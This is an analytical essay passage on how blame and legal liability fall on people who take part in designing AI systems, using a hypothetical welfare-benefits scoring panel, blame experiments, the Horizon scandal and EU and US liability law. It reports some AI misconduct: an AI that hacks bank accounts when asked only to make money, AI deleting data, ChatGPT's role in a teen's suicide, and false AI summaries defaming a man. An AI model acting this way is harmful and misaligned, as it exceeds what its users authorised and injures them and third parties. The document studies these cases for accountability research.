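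Even when Ana is at fault for refusing, she is at fault towards the other recipients, for what she did after the harm. Her refusal would not make her to blame for the stopped payments or reduce what the city owes her. The official also could not explain the city's inaction by saying that no recipient came forward, since the city could have asked the engineers.

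## How people in fact blame those who had a say

Ana is embarrassed about her vote because she expects other people to hold it against her. The official apparently expects the same, since he brings up the vote when recipients complain. Psychologists could easily test whether they are right.

Researchers could tell a few hundred people about a scoring tool that wrongly stopped a woman's benefits. Half would read that the city alone chose the tool's setting. The other half would read that a panel of recipients chose it and that the woman voted with the majority. All of them would rate how much blame the woman, the city and the developer deserved. A more thorough experiment would also vary how she voted and whether she had seen the error rates, since both ought to affect how people judge her.

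No published experiment appears to have tested whether people blame users for a system's harms when those users helped design it. Researchers have studied blame in related situations, such as when people use a finished AI system or share a medical decision. Some studies measured how onlookers blame other people, and others measured how people feel about their own decisions.

The experiment would need the half who read nothing about a panel, because onlookers can turn against victims who had no say. In 1966 the psychologists Melvin Lerner and Carolyn Simmons had students watch a woman who seemed to be getting painful electric shocks. Students who expected her suffering to continue thought less of her than students who could end it. Lerner argued that people want to believe the world is fair, so they look for something wrong with anyone who suffers for no reason. Thinking less of a victim isn't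 quite the same as blaming her, but if onlookers would judge Carla harshly just because the tool flagged her, some of the blame Ana gets may have nothing to do with her vote.

### Users and victims of AI systems

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *Credit and blame for AI-generated content*, came closest to the missing experiment. They asked 1,802 people in the United States, Britain, China and Singapore to judge someone who had produced a text with either a standard language model or one further trained on the user's own earlier writing. Participants generally gave users of the personalised model more credit for a good text but did not blame them significantly more for a harmful one, except to some extent in China.

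This is mildly reassuring for participants who only supply data. But the user in these stories also chose to run the model, and that choice may already have determined how much people blamed her. Her writing had also shaped a tool for her own use, whereas Ana's vote affected every recipient in the city.

Onlookers seem to care who decided how a system would do its work. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, ran five experiments about an AI system that hacks into bank accounts. When the user had asked it only to make money, 50 people rated the user's blame at an average of 45 out of 100 and the AI's at 78. In a later experiment, people who read that the user had told it to hack the accounts rated the user's blame at 87 and the AI's at 47.

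Ana also helped to decide how a system would work, so people might blame her too. But unlike Ana, the user who ordered the hacking meant to steal, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of that intention from the effect of choosing the method.

Carro and Lagnado then added a developer to the story. In one version, the developer had skipped its security tests, and in another it had discovered the danger and released the system anyway. People who read about a developer blamed the user less than people who read the story without one, particularly if the user had asked only for money. The two groups blamed the AI about equally.

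In the last experiment, Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the theft and a tool that carried it out. This change alone lowered average blame from 50 to 28 for the user who had asked only for money, even though the user had done the same thing in both versions. People rated each party on a separate scale, so they could blame one more without blaming another less.

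People therefore treat blame, at least partly, as a fixed sum, although there are good reasons to deny that it is one. In these stories the user benefited from this. A developer might hope to benefit in the same way by counting users among a system's makers, but none of the stories in these experiments described that. The developer may also be harder to excuse than the user was. People judged it about the same whether it had ignored its test results or never run the tests. Even when the user had ordered the theft, people thought the developer was in the best position to foresee the harm.

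*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that blame can move to victims. In the study, 199 Americans each acted as a juror in two of four invented cases. In one case, criminals faked a kidnapping with a cloned voice, and in another, an AI system deleted a business's data. Each juror divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI itself. The researchers then explained that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked the jurors to divide the fault again without it.

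About 36% of the jurors had given the AI some of the fault in at least one case. When they divided the fault again without the AI, the victim or the user got some of its share in 71 of the 97 judgements that had blamed it. The jurors could instead have given that whole share to the company that deployed the AI, much as an employer answers for an employee. One juror had originally given the victim 10%, the company 40%, the user 35% and the AI 15%. Without the AI, the juror raised the victim's share to 25% and the user's to 45%, and lowered the company's to 30%.

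The figure of 71 makes the shift look larger than it was. The jurors' percentages had to add up to 100, so removing one party raised the others' shares even if their relative proportions stayed the same. Nguyen and colleagues therefore also counted the cases in which the victim or the user gained more than this proportional increase, and found 26. The victim was among those who gained in 13 of them. Since the jurors made 389 usable judgements, a disproportionate shift of the AI's blame to the victim was uncommon.

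Blame assigned to victims could still cost them a lot of money, because some American states reduce or refuse compensation if the victim was partly at fault. In the last part of the experiment, jurors learned about such rules, and a calculator showed them what their percentages would cost each side. They rarely changed their answers enough to make a victim eligible or ineligible for payment.

None of these victims had helped to design the AI, so the experiment shows how onlookers blame victims in general, without showing what participation adds. It does suggest that participation might matter if jurors have some blame that they cannot assign to a machine, because they could assign it to a victim who had voted for the system. Earlier research on real jurors by Hans, which Nguyen and colleagues cite, found that jurors held companies to a higher standard than individuals but were also more suspicious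 of injured individuals.

What onlookers pay attention to may also affect whom they blame. In three studies with 1,153 people, *Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) found that people blamed both developers and users heavily for harmful decisions by AI. Whether the system could explain its decisions made no difference. Blame of developers depended mostly on how unfair the decision seemed, and blame of users more on how harmful it was. The users in these studies resemble the city and its caseworkers more than they resemble Ana, because they put a system to use. But if recipients want people to look at what the developer did, the results give them a reason to talk about the missing error rates as well as the missed rent.

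### Officials who hand over a decision

The city's excuse is that it let other people choose. Oliver James and colleagues tested a similar excuse in 2016 by asking about 1,000 people in England whom they blamed for badly maintained streets. People blamed local politicians less when they read that a unit inside the council managed the work than when they read that the politicians managed it themselves. Reading that a private firm managed it did not reduce the politicians' blame. Delegating work can therefore reduce the blame politicians receive, depending on who takes it over, but this experiment did not test delegating to a panel of citizens.

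The economists Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher studied delegation with real money in 2012. In their game, a leader could divide money equally among four players, or take most of it for himself and a deputy and leave the other two with very little. He could also let the deputy decide. One of the other two players could then pay to punish the others. The leader got most of the punishment if he chose the unfair division himself, but the deputy got most of it if the leader left the choice to him and he chose unfairly.

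This is the kind of blame-shifting the footnote describes, and the people doing the blaming had lost money themselves. But the deputy knew exactly what each division would do and profited from the unfair one, while Ana had no figures and lost her benefits. Her case would be more like the deputy's if she had voted to put extra points on people in shared housing, which protected her at Carla's expense. If a city gave the panel real power over other people's payments, Carla would probably direct much of her anger at the panel.

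### Patients who share a decision

Doctors have long asked people to take part in decisions that may hurt them. In *Reactions of Potential Jurors to a Hypothetical Malpractice Suit*, Barry, Wescott and colleagues (2008) studied how this affects the blame doctors receive. Their story, based on a real lawsuit, was about a man who did not have the PSA blood test for prostate cancer and later turned out to have the disease. The test was controversial because it could lead to harmful treatment and nobody had shown that it did more good than harm.

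*Can shared decision-making reduce medical malpractice litigation?* (Durand, Moulton and colleagues, 2015) describes a study in which Barry and colleagues divided 47 members of the public into six groups and asked them to act as jurors. Three groups learned that the doctor's notes mentioned no discussion of the test's advantages and drawbacks, and 83% of their members thought he had failed to meet the standard of care. The other three learned that the notes recorded such a discussion and the patient's decision to decline the test, and 72% of their members thought the doctor had met the standard. All the jurors then watched a video explaining the test to patients and imagined that this patient had seen it before declining. Under that assumption, 94% sided with the doctor.

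The study is small, and Durand and colleagues gave it only 10 points out of 26 for quality. The jurors who watched the video had already discussed the case and voted once, so their first vote may have influenced their second. They also heard no medical experts, whose evidence would be important in a real trial.

More importantly, the jurors voted only on the doctor and were not asked whether the patient was to blame for his cancer. They seem to have treated the recorded discussion as evidence that the doctor had taken care, which is the legitimate version of the city's excuse.

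The jurors may also have relied heavily on the paperwork. One said of the undocumented discussion, "Not documented, not done." That rule is sensible when a doctor claims to have informed a patient, but a city with neat minutes of a bad consultation might persuade the same jurors, unless somebody told them what the panel had not seen.

Consultation could also affect how readily harmed people blame an organisation. Durand and colleagues discuss a study of statements by 45 people who had sued over medical care. In 71% of the statements, the researchers found problems in the relationship with the doctor, such as the doctor dismissing the views of the patient or family. Because everyone in the study had sued, it cannot show that patients whose doctors listened would have sued less often. Durand and colleagues screened 6,562 records and found no study in a clinical setting that tested whether sharing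 decisions reduces lawsuits. If it does, the reason could be better decisions, or only that people are less willing to complain about a decision they helped to make.

### Asking patients to guard their own safety

Some hospitals ask patients to help prevent mistakes, for example by checking their medicines or reminding staff to wash their hands. In 2005 Vikki Entwistle and colleagues warned that such campaigns could shift responsibility to patients. A patient who feels too intimidated to question a nurse and then catches an infection might be told that she should have spoken up. Like the footnote, this was a warning about what could happen, not a count of cases.

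The fake kidnapping experiment suggests how this might happen. Nguyen and colleagues asked jurors whether each party had helped to cause the harm, had an obligation to prevent it, and was capable of preventing it. The answers predicted fairly well whom the jurors blamed. When two parties had both caused a harm unintentionally, and a juror thought one had more obligation and capability to prevent it, the juror assigned that party at least as much fault as the other in 84% of comparisons. A leaflet that tells patients to check their medicines could make onlookers think that patients have a new obligation, but it would not make a sedated patient any more capable of meeting it.

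OpenAI's reminder to check ChatGPT's answers could change onlookers' expectations in the same way. Maitra and colleagues cite a study in which AI assistants misrepresented the news 45% of the time. If a user repeats such an error, onlookers may think it was her job to catch it.

Patients who watch for mistakes are more like operators than participants. A patient who helped write the hospital's rules for giving out medicines would be a participant, and onlookers might then think she had an obligation to foresee what could go wrong. In the benefits example, the city could create the same impression by calling its panel a "safety board", even if it told the members no more than before.

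### Customers who do part of the work

Companies often let customers do some of the work, and marketing researchers have studied how this affects customers' opinions of the firm. Bendapudi and Leone (2003), in *Psychological Implications of Customer Participation in Co-Production*, gave 124 American students stories about a customer called Pat, who buys things such as a bookshelf, a pair of jeans and a lawyer's letter. The firm does everything in some versions, while in others Pat does part of the work, such as assembling the shelf. The students rated how satisfied Pat would be with the firm.

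In all six kinds of purchase, when the result was better than expected, Pat was less satisfied with the firm after doing some of the work, probably because Pat took part of the credit. When the result was worse than expected, doing some of the work made no significant difference to Pat's satisfaction in any of the six. Pat seemed to take some credit for good results without accepting blame for bad ones, which psychologists call self-serving bias.

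A second experiment, with 135 students, gave Pat a choice about whether to do the work. In four of the six purchases, a Pat who had chosen to do the work was now more satisfied with the firm after a disappointing result than a Pat who had left the work to the firm. This is worrying because the disappointment never had anything to do with Pat's work. The firm got a better rating even though Pat had put the shelf together correctly and it was less sturdy than expected.

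If participants in design react the same way, a city could benefit from inviting volunteers. Ana chose to join the panel, so she might be less critical of the city than Carla, even about the error rates, which had nothing to do with her vote. But satisfaction isn't the same as blame, and the students were guessing how an imaginary customer would feel about a shelf. A recipient who cannot pay her rent may be much less forgiving. Still, having a choice about taking part can change how people judge a bad result, so an experiment on panels should include people who had to attend as well as volunteers.

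### Guilt among people who made the choice

Some people blame themselves without prompting from others. In *Tragic Choices*, Botti, Orfali and Iyengar (2009) studied parents whose newborn babies had died after doctors withdrew or limited life support. They analysed nine interviews from the United States, where the parents had made the decision, and ten from France, where doctors had. The American parents often mentioned guilt. One mother said, "I felt I played a part in an execution." None of the French parents mentioned guilt.

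The two groups differed in other ways. French doctors tended to give parents less information, and American hospitals changed their medical teams more often, which left parents with less support. Botti and colleagues therefore asked 177 students to imagine being the parent of such a baby. Some had to decide whether to withdraw treatment. Others read that the doctors had decided to withdraw treatment, either after explaining the alternative or without mentioning it.

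On a scale from 1 to 9, students who chose to withdraw treatment rated their negative feelings at 7.35 on average. Those who learned about the alternative but left the decision to the doctors rated theirs at 6.61. Students who never heard about the alternative felt no better than those who chose, rating theirs at 7.53. The students who chose felt bad even though they were more confident than the others that the decision was right.

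In another experiment, the doctors added that in their opinion nothing else could be done. Students who then chose to withdraw treatment felt no worse than those for whom the doctors made the choice. Botti and colleagues think this was because the students who chose no longer saw themselves as the cause of the death. Guilt was only one of the six or seven feelings in these scores, which also included nervousness and distress, so the experiments are weaker evidence about self-blame than the interviews.

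A larger French study suggests that sharing a decision is easier to bear than making it alone. In *Living with a Crucial Decision*, Caeymaex, Speranza and colleagues (2011) talked to 164 parents, on average almost three years after their baby died. Of the 78 they interviewed in person, 31 said they had shared the decision with doctors, 18 said doctors had made it, and six said they had made it themselves after hearing the medical facts. The rest said nobody had made a decision before the baby died.

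Parents generally valued sharing the decision, and most of those who had shared it said that doing so offered some protection against guilt, though many still felt guilty. Most of the six who had decided by themselves described the experience negatively, and one father said that the doctors "left us really completely alone". Six parents are too few for a firm conclusion, but their accounts fit what the American parents said.

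These parents had done nothing wrong. They had usually chosen what most specialists would have advised, for a child they loved. Their guilt shows that people can feel to blame because they made a choice, even when the choice wasn't wrong. Ana could feel the same way about Carla, though probably less strongly, since she cast one of ten votes about people she mostly didn't know.

Her guilt could then affect how others judge her. If she tells the council how sorry she is about her vote, councillors may take this as a confession, although Kutz would expect regret even from someone who made no difference. The French parents found it helpful when doctors said explicitly that they shared the responsibility. A city could similarly tell the panel in writing, before the vote, that the city will answer for whatever setting it uses.

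### The Post Office Horizon scandal

The British Post Office blamed subpostmasters for a computer system's faults without needing to say that they had helped to design it. Subpostmasters, most of whom are self-employed, run local post offices. From 1999 the Post Office had them keep their accounts on Horizon, a system built by a company that later became part of Fujitsu. Horizon sometimes showed that money was missing when it wasn't. The Post Office demanded that subpostmasters pay these shortfalls out of their own money, and it prosecuted many of them for theft or false accounting. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that used Horizon's figures. Some went to prison, and others lost their homes or businesses.

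In 2019 the High Court judge Peter Fraser found that errors in Horizon had caused shortfalls and that its early version was not remotely robust. Fujitsu's staff could also change branch accounts from a distance, which the Post Office had long denied. In 2024 Parliament passed a law that quashed hundreds of the convictions.

Subpostmasters had very little to do with Horizon's design. Some used the system in trials before the national rollout and reported trouble balancing their accounts. They could report a fault, but they could not delay the system until somebody fixed it. Their national federation supported Horizon for years, but Fraser found that it was not independent of the Post Office, which it depended on for money. Like Dan in the benefits example, the federation could hardly accept a system on behalf of people whose interests it was failing to protect.

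The Post Office blamed subpostmasters because they ran the branches where the money seemed to be missing, so they resemble the operators in Elish's moral crumple zone more than they resemble Ana. The case is a reason not to attribute too much to participation, because an organisation that trusts its software and has power over the people who use it can blame them effectively without ever having consulted them.

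If subpostmasters had taken part in the design, the Post Office's lawyers might also have told juries that subpostmasters had tested and approved the accounting screens, so any mistake must have been the defendant's own. That would have been a bad argument, since a screen can look right while the software behind it loses a transaction. But jurors had no easy way to examine the software, and they would easily have understood a signed approval from the defendant's colleagues.

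Participation might also have protected subpostmasters. Helpline staff told many of them that nobody else was having such problems, so they faced the shortfalls alone and some began to doubt themselves. A panel of subpostmasters that met every month could have compared experiences and found the same problems in other branches. If its members had also had the right to see Fujitsu's records of known errors and speak about them in public, they could have given evidence for a colleague on trial. A place on an ordinary advisory panel does not guarantee those rights.

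## Liability rules and fairer ways to divide responsibility

The law could give participants some of those rights. It also determines how a harmed person's own conduct affects her compensation. If a court found Ana partly at fault, the city might owe her less, or nothing. But judges and legislators mostly developed these rules for careless drivers and people who misuse machines, not for people who help design a system.

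### How the law treats an injured person's own fault

Suppose a defective machine injures a woman who had ignored a warning light. A jury values her losses at $100,000 and puts 80% of the fault on the manufacturer and 20% on her. Under comparative fault, the rule in most American states, her award falls by 20% to $80,000. Under the older rule of contributory negligence, which a handful of states still apply, she gets nothing if any carelessness on her part contributed to the injury. If the jury had put 60% of the fault on her, some comparative-fault states would still give her $40,000, but most would give her nothing because they deny compensation to anyone whose share of the fault is more than about half.

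Many American courts no longer treat assumption of risk as a complete defence unless the injured person signed an agreement not to sue. Without such an agreement, they ask whether she was careless to go ahead despite a known danger, and if so they reduce her award as they would for any other carelessness.

Under these rules, a court can find a person at fault merely for failing to protect herself, so legal fault is not the same as moral blame. A 20% reduction in her damages doesn't mean she deserves a fifth of the blame.

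To reduce Ana's compensation, the city would have to show that she was careless of her own interests when she voted for the stricter setting. That would be difficult, since the engineers never showed the panel how often the tool made mistakes. Ana could also argue that the setting would have passed without her vote, though courts don't always accept this argument when several people's acts combine to cause a harm.

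Carla's compensation may be in more danger than Ana's. Many American states make each wrongdoer pay only for its own share of the fault, and some let a defendant assign part of the fault to people outside the lawsuit. In a state with both rules, the city could argue that the eight panel members who voted yes were 30% at fault. If the jury agreed, the city would owe Carla 30% less, and she would have to seek the rest from those eight members, who are welfare recipients. The city would still have to prove that they had done something wrong, and no court appears to have accepted this argument against members of a design panel.

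### Goods built to someone else's design

The legal rules closest to the footnote's worry protect suppliers who follow another party's design. *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) concerned a Marine helicopter copilot who drowned after a crash. His father argued that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outwards, against the pressure of the water. The US Supreme Court held that a military contractor is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment matched them, and the contractor warned the government about dangers that only the contractor knew of.

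The developer of the benefits tool could not meet similar conditions by citing the panel's involvement. The panel chose between two settings that the developer had drawn up, so it specified nothing, and the engineers withheld the error rates from it. The rule also concerns a customer with the power to dictate a design. The copilot had not written the helicopter's specifications, so his case does not show that people lose compensation by giving advice.

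European law has a narrower rule for component makers, who can escape liability if the defect comes from the finished product's design or from instructions the product's manufacturer gave them. Neither rule reduces an injured person's claim because she advised on the design, and no case appears to do so.

### The European directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to change their laws to comply. After a correction in May 2026, the directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December, while the old rules continue to cover earlier products. Software counts as a product. The European Parliament's *New Product Liability Directive* explains that injured people have to show that the product was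 defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but do not have to prove negligence.

When responsibility is shared, the directive would protect Carla better than some American states would. A manufacturer's liability to an injured person is not reduced when a third party also contributed to the damage, so the developer could not use Ana's vote to pay Carla less. A court may reduce or refuse Ana's own compensation only if she was at fault. The preamble in the Council of the EU's text gives the example of someone who negligently fails to install an update that would have prevented the damage. Voting without the test results is very different from ignoring an update, but national courts will have to decide what counts as fault.

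What Ana knew would not make the product less defective, because the test is the safety "that the public at large is entitled to expect", not what one person expected. A manufacturer also cannot make a defective product safe by listing its dangers in a warning. The developer therefore could not defend a dangerous setting by showing that ten people had heard about the false alarms.

Read literally, the directive might even count some participants as manufacturers, because its definition includes any person who "develops" a product. But a manufacturer can escape liability by proving that it neither supplied the product nor brought it into use. Panel members do neither, so this defense should protect them.

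The directive could also help participants find out what a developer knew. A claimant who presents a plausible case can ask a court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. If the defendant refuses, the court will presume the product was defective. If the directive covered her case, Ana could use this rule to demand the error rates.

Unfortunately, Ana could not use the directive to recover her benefits. It covers death, personal injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data, but not discrimination or purely financial loss on their own. The same gap affects people who buy AI agents, which carry out tasks on a person's behalf. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan makes the client bear the losses from an AI agent, and notes that the directive would not make a seller repay lost money. If losing her income caused Ana a medically recognised psychological illness,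 she might have a claim for that illness. Otherwise she would depend on national law, including the welfare rules that entitle her to the payments.

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate directive to make it easier to sue over AI under national fault rules, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new AI liability rules in October 2026. A leading centre-right member replied that the EU's AI Act already provides a full rulebook.

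### Current disputes about users

In 2019 George McGee drove a Tesla with the Autopilot driving system through an intersection in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 miles an hour while reaching for a phone he had dropped. The car hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Tesla argued that McGee alone was at fault. In August 2025 the jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* assigned 33% of the fault to Tesla and 67% to McGee, who had already reached a settlement. As CBT News reports, the jury awarded $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla.

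The victims' lawyers had argued that the name "Autopilot" was misleading, and that Tesla should have restricted the system to suitable roads and made sure drivers paid attention. The jury apparently accepted that careless use and bad design could both contribute to a crash. But Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) points out that a driver assigned this share of the fault would collect nothing from Tesla in most states. Under the European directive, if a court found the car defective, McGee's carelessness would not reduce what Tesla owed bystanders.

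Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) filed a brief in July supporting the company, and a coalition led by the Chamber filed another. A Florida bill to limit the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems died in committee in March, but Electrek notes that its sponsor can introduce it again.

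OpenAI made a similar argument about Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued the company that August. In its formal answer in November, OpenAI argued that his "misuse" of ChatGPT had at least contributed to his death. It cited terms that require users under 18 to have a parent's consent and forbid using the service for self-harm or bypassing its safeguards.

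This defence would be harder to make under the European directive. The rules cover, for example, a chatbot that induces a user to harm himself, according to Bloomberg Law's *EU’s New Rules Clarify AI Liability for Consumer Damages*. A company cannot use a contract to limit its liability to an injured person, and courts must consider foreseeable misuse when they judge whether a product is defective. Courts could still consider the user's own fault, so they would have to decide how much care a distressed teenager should have taken.

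OpenAI has also been sued over harm that a user allegedly did to other people. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company asked a Florida federal court to dismiss a suit alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned.

In June 2026 a Munich court held Google liable for the summaries that its AI writes above search results. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that the court rejected the defence that "users can check for themselves" and treated the summaries as an expression of Google's own business. The ruling may not stand. The defence is particularly weak when a false summary harms someone other than the reader, because that person cannot make readers check it. Schneier mentions Ashley MacIsaac, a Canadian fiddler who is suing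 Google in Ontario because its AI wrongly identified him as a sex offender.

McGee and Raine used finished products, and Google's defence was about people who read finished answers, so none of these disputes concerns people who took part in design. If a court applied the Munich court's reasoning to the benefits tool, it might treat a stopped payment as the city's own act, regardless of who had recommended the setting.

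### Compensation without settling blame

Cooper and colleagues would make the law depend less on blame. They favour strict liability for a range of harms that many people contribute to, and would place it on those best positioned to prevent the harm. Carla would then have to show only that the tool wrongly stopped her payments and what this cost her, not which engineer withheld the error rates or which official approved the setting. The city or the developer would pay her, and the two could then dispute how to divide the cost.

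Cooper and colleagues also expect strict liability to encourage care. Suppose the stricter setting wrongly stops the payments of 60 people a year, who lose 900 euros each, or 54,000 euros in total. A caseworker who could catch all these mistakes would cost the city 45,000 euros a year. If the city pays nothing for false alarms, it has no financial reason to hire her. If it has to compensate every victim, hiring her saves it 9,000 euros. But if only half the victims make a claim, the city will pay 27,000 euros, which is cheaper than employing her. Strict liability therefore works poorly when victims don't know that they have a claim. Carla, for example, wouldn't know if nobody had told her about the tool.

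Someone also has to decide who can best prevent the harm. The developer knows the error rates, but the city can change the setting and have caseworkers check files. Legislators could make each of them liable for the whole loss, so that a victim could choose which to sue. Panel members would be poor candidates for liability because they could neither test the tool nor switch it off.

Strict liability doesn't necessarily keep the victim's conduct out of court either. The European directive imposes liability without fault but allows reductions for the injured person's own fault, so the official could still bring up Ana's vote. Legislators could forbid defendants to use a victim's advice about a design in this way, but Cooper and colleagues don't propose such a rule.

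Compensation would not guarantee an explanation, either. The city might send Carla 900 euros every time the tool made a mistake and never tell her why the mistakes continued.

### Giving participation legal backing

Maas and Moreno Inglés (2024) argue in *Beyond Participatory AI* that a participant who depends on a developer's goodwill is in some ways like the subject of a kind dictator, who may treat people well but doesn't have to continue. If developers choose whom to invite and which suggestions to follow, they can ignore participants whenever it suits them. Maas and Moreno Inglés find little help in the EU's AI Act. Its preamble says that companies should involve outsiders "when relevant" and that organisations using high-risk systems "could" involve them, which leaves the choice to those companies and organisations.

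They want the law to give participation "teeth" by requiring a specially trained, independent person or body to take part in the design process. This party would suggest whom to include and check that developers considered what participants told them. Developers would have to disclose what they discussed, what participants said and how the developers used it. Participants could contest that account.

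This would make it harder to leave objections out of the record, as one summary of Amsterdam's Smart Check did when it omitted the advice to stop. It might not have helped Ana, because the proposal requires developers to disclose what they learned from participants, and in her case the engineers did not share what they themselves knew. An independent party could have solved this only with a right to see the test results. Maas and Moreno Inglés also do not specify what would happen if a developer ignored a successful objection. Oakland's ordinance, for example, makes consultation compulsory but leaves the decision to others.

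Maas and Moreno Inglés admit that legislators would struggle to specify how many people to include or which groups, since even two hospitals in the same country may work differently. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich objects more generally that participation takes time and money and may lead to worse decisions. Maas and Moreno Inglés accept that participation is expensive, but think it is worthwhile because medicine, finance and the courts rely so much on AI that people can no longer opt out of it.

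They also suggest exploring systems that users own, for instance through cooperatives. Ownership would give participants far more power, but it could make them liable. If a recipients' cooperative developed the benefits tool and sold it to the city, the cooperative would be the manufacturer under European law. Its members would need a legal structure that protected their own savings if the tool injured someone.

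### Recording who influenced what

*Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (Mushkani, 2026) proposes a "Participation Ledger", a machine-readable record that outsiders can audit. Each entry links a participant's contribution to a change in the system, and links that change to a test that anyone can repeat. Suppose participants notice that an AI model draws public squares without wheelchair paths. The ledger would record their complaint, the developers' correction and a set of prompts for checking whether the paths appear. The developers would run the same prompts on every later version.

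The ledger would also record what participants had consented to and how they were to be paid. Authorised community representatives could use "Capability Vouchers" to ask an organisation to pause a function or restrict it until it passed certain tests. "Participation Credits" would record when someone's contribution proved useful again, such as when her test caught a new fault, so that the organisation could pay her.

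Mushkani based the ledger's design on documents from four urban AI projects. None of the projects fully explained which contributions led to which changes, and only one clearly reported how it compensated participants. A ledger would be a considerable improvement on these records, but Mushkani has not tested one in a working public service.

A record that credits participants could also help others blame them. If the city's ledger recorded an 8 to 2 vote as the reason for the stricter setting, the official could produce the entry whenever a recipient complained. The entry would be true, and hard to remove because the log is designed to reveal deletions. Mushkani recognises that organisations might use a ledger to track individuals or penalise dissent, and suggests using pseudonyms and crediting whole groups. Pseudonyms would give limited protection to a panel of ten whose members know one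 another and have met the officials.

A more serious problem is that developers would write many of the entries. Mushkani explains that the ledger records what maintainers claim to have changed in response to participants, and does not establish what caused the change. A developer that had always preferred the stricter setting could record the panel's vote as the reason for it, and the log would preserve that misleading entry as securely as an accurate one.

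Two extra rules would make the ledger safer for participants, though Mushkani does not propose them as protection against blame. Participants should be able to add a correction to any entry about them. An entry about a vote should list the options, who chose them, what information the voters received and who approved the result. The city's ledger would then show that the engineers had the error rates and the panel did not.

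Ben's vote against the stricter setting changed nothing, so a ledger organised around influence might contain little about him. But if he argued that the tool should wrongly flag no more than ten people a year, the city could still record that limit and check every month whether the tool had exceeded it. If it had, a representative could request a pause, but the ledger has no legal force of its own, so the city would have to grant the request only if it had agreed to do so.

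### Agreeing on responsibilities beforehand

In *A Rawlsian Approach to Distribute Responsibilities in Networks* (2010), the philosopher Neelke Doorn proposed a way for people who work together to distribute responsibilities among themselves. She used John Rawls's idea of wide reflective equilibrium, which people reach by adjusting their judgements about particular cases, their moral principles and their background theories until all of these fit together. People with different theories may still accept the same arrangement for different reasons. Doorn looks for a distribution of responsibilities that everyone involved can accept in this way.

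Doorn tried the method on a hypothetical network. The moral theories that participants endorsed did not predict how they distributed responsibilities, but their opinions converged somewhat during the exercise. She also identified two requirements for a good distribution. It should be fair to the people who receive the responsibilities and complete, so that every important task is assigned to someone.

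In the benefits example, the developer, the city and the panel could list the tasks before anyone voted. The engineers might accept a duty to report the error rates, and Ana a duty to mention any problems she knew about from her dealings with the benefits office. They might also find that nobody was responsible for checking a file before payments stopped. Ana could then ask the city to add a caseworker's check while that was still easy to do.

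Agreement is less reassuring when one side pays the other's benefits. Ana might accept a responsibility because she is afraid to refuse it. Carla would not be asked to agree, although the arrangement would affect her just as much. The method also assigns duties without settling blame. If an engineer failed to report the error rates, others would still have to find out whether he had a good excuse.

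### Terms of a fair participation agreement

A city could put some of these protections into a written agreement with its panel. None of these writers drafts such an agreement, so the terms below are inferences from their proposals and the law.

The agreement should let members record their dissent, including objections to the whole project and requests for options that are not on the ballot. Ben could then prove he had opposed the stricter setting, and Ana could prove she had asked for a caseworker's check. But members would lose privacy, because a list of names would show the benefits office which recipients had criticised it and would identify everyone who voted yes. An independent body could keep the names and release a member's record only at her request, but someone would have to pay for that body, and members would have to trust it.

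Before any vote, the developer should disclose how many honest people each setting is likely to flag, how uncertain that estimate is and how long the city takes to correct a mistake. Scanlon would count such information among the conditions that make a choice valuable. But disclosure can increase the developer's legal risk. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, observe that companies which warn honestly about dangers create evidence that they foresaw them, and expect company lawyers to discourage candour. A developer can answer that openness shows care, but only if it also acted on what it knew. Participants would also lose an excuse. Once Ana had seen the figures, she could no longer defend a reckless vote by saying that nobody had shown them to her.

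Members should not have to give up any claim for compensation by joining. This is already the law for injuries that the European directive covers, since a manufacturer cannot exclude its liability by contract. For lost benefits, the agreement would have to include this protection. In the agreement, the city and the developer should also promise not to use a member's honest advice or vote to reduce what they owe her or anyone else. Without that promise, Ana could keep her right to sue and still lose part of her award. The promise could increase what the developer has to pay, so the developer might charge the city more or avoid consultation. The promise would also need an exception for members who deliberately mislead the developer, and lawyers could then argue about whether a mistaken answer had been a lie.

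Finally, the agreement should state that the developer remains answerable for the tool's design and testing, and that the city remains answerable for the decision to use it, whatever the panel recommends. Both would have to explain their conduct to people the tool had harmed, including those who were not on the panel. In return, the developer would probably want the right to reject any setting it considers unsafe. That is reasonable, but it would give the panel less power, and the developer could misuse the right to block changes that were merely expensive. The developer should therefore have to provide its reasons in writing, along with the test results, so that the panel could challenge them before the city decides.
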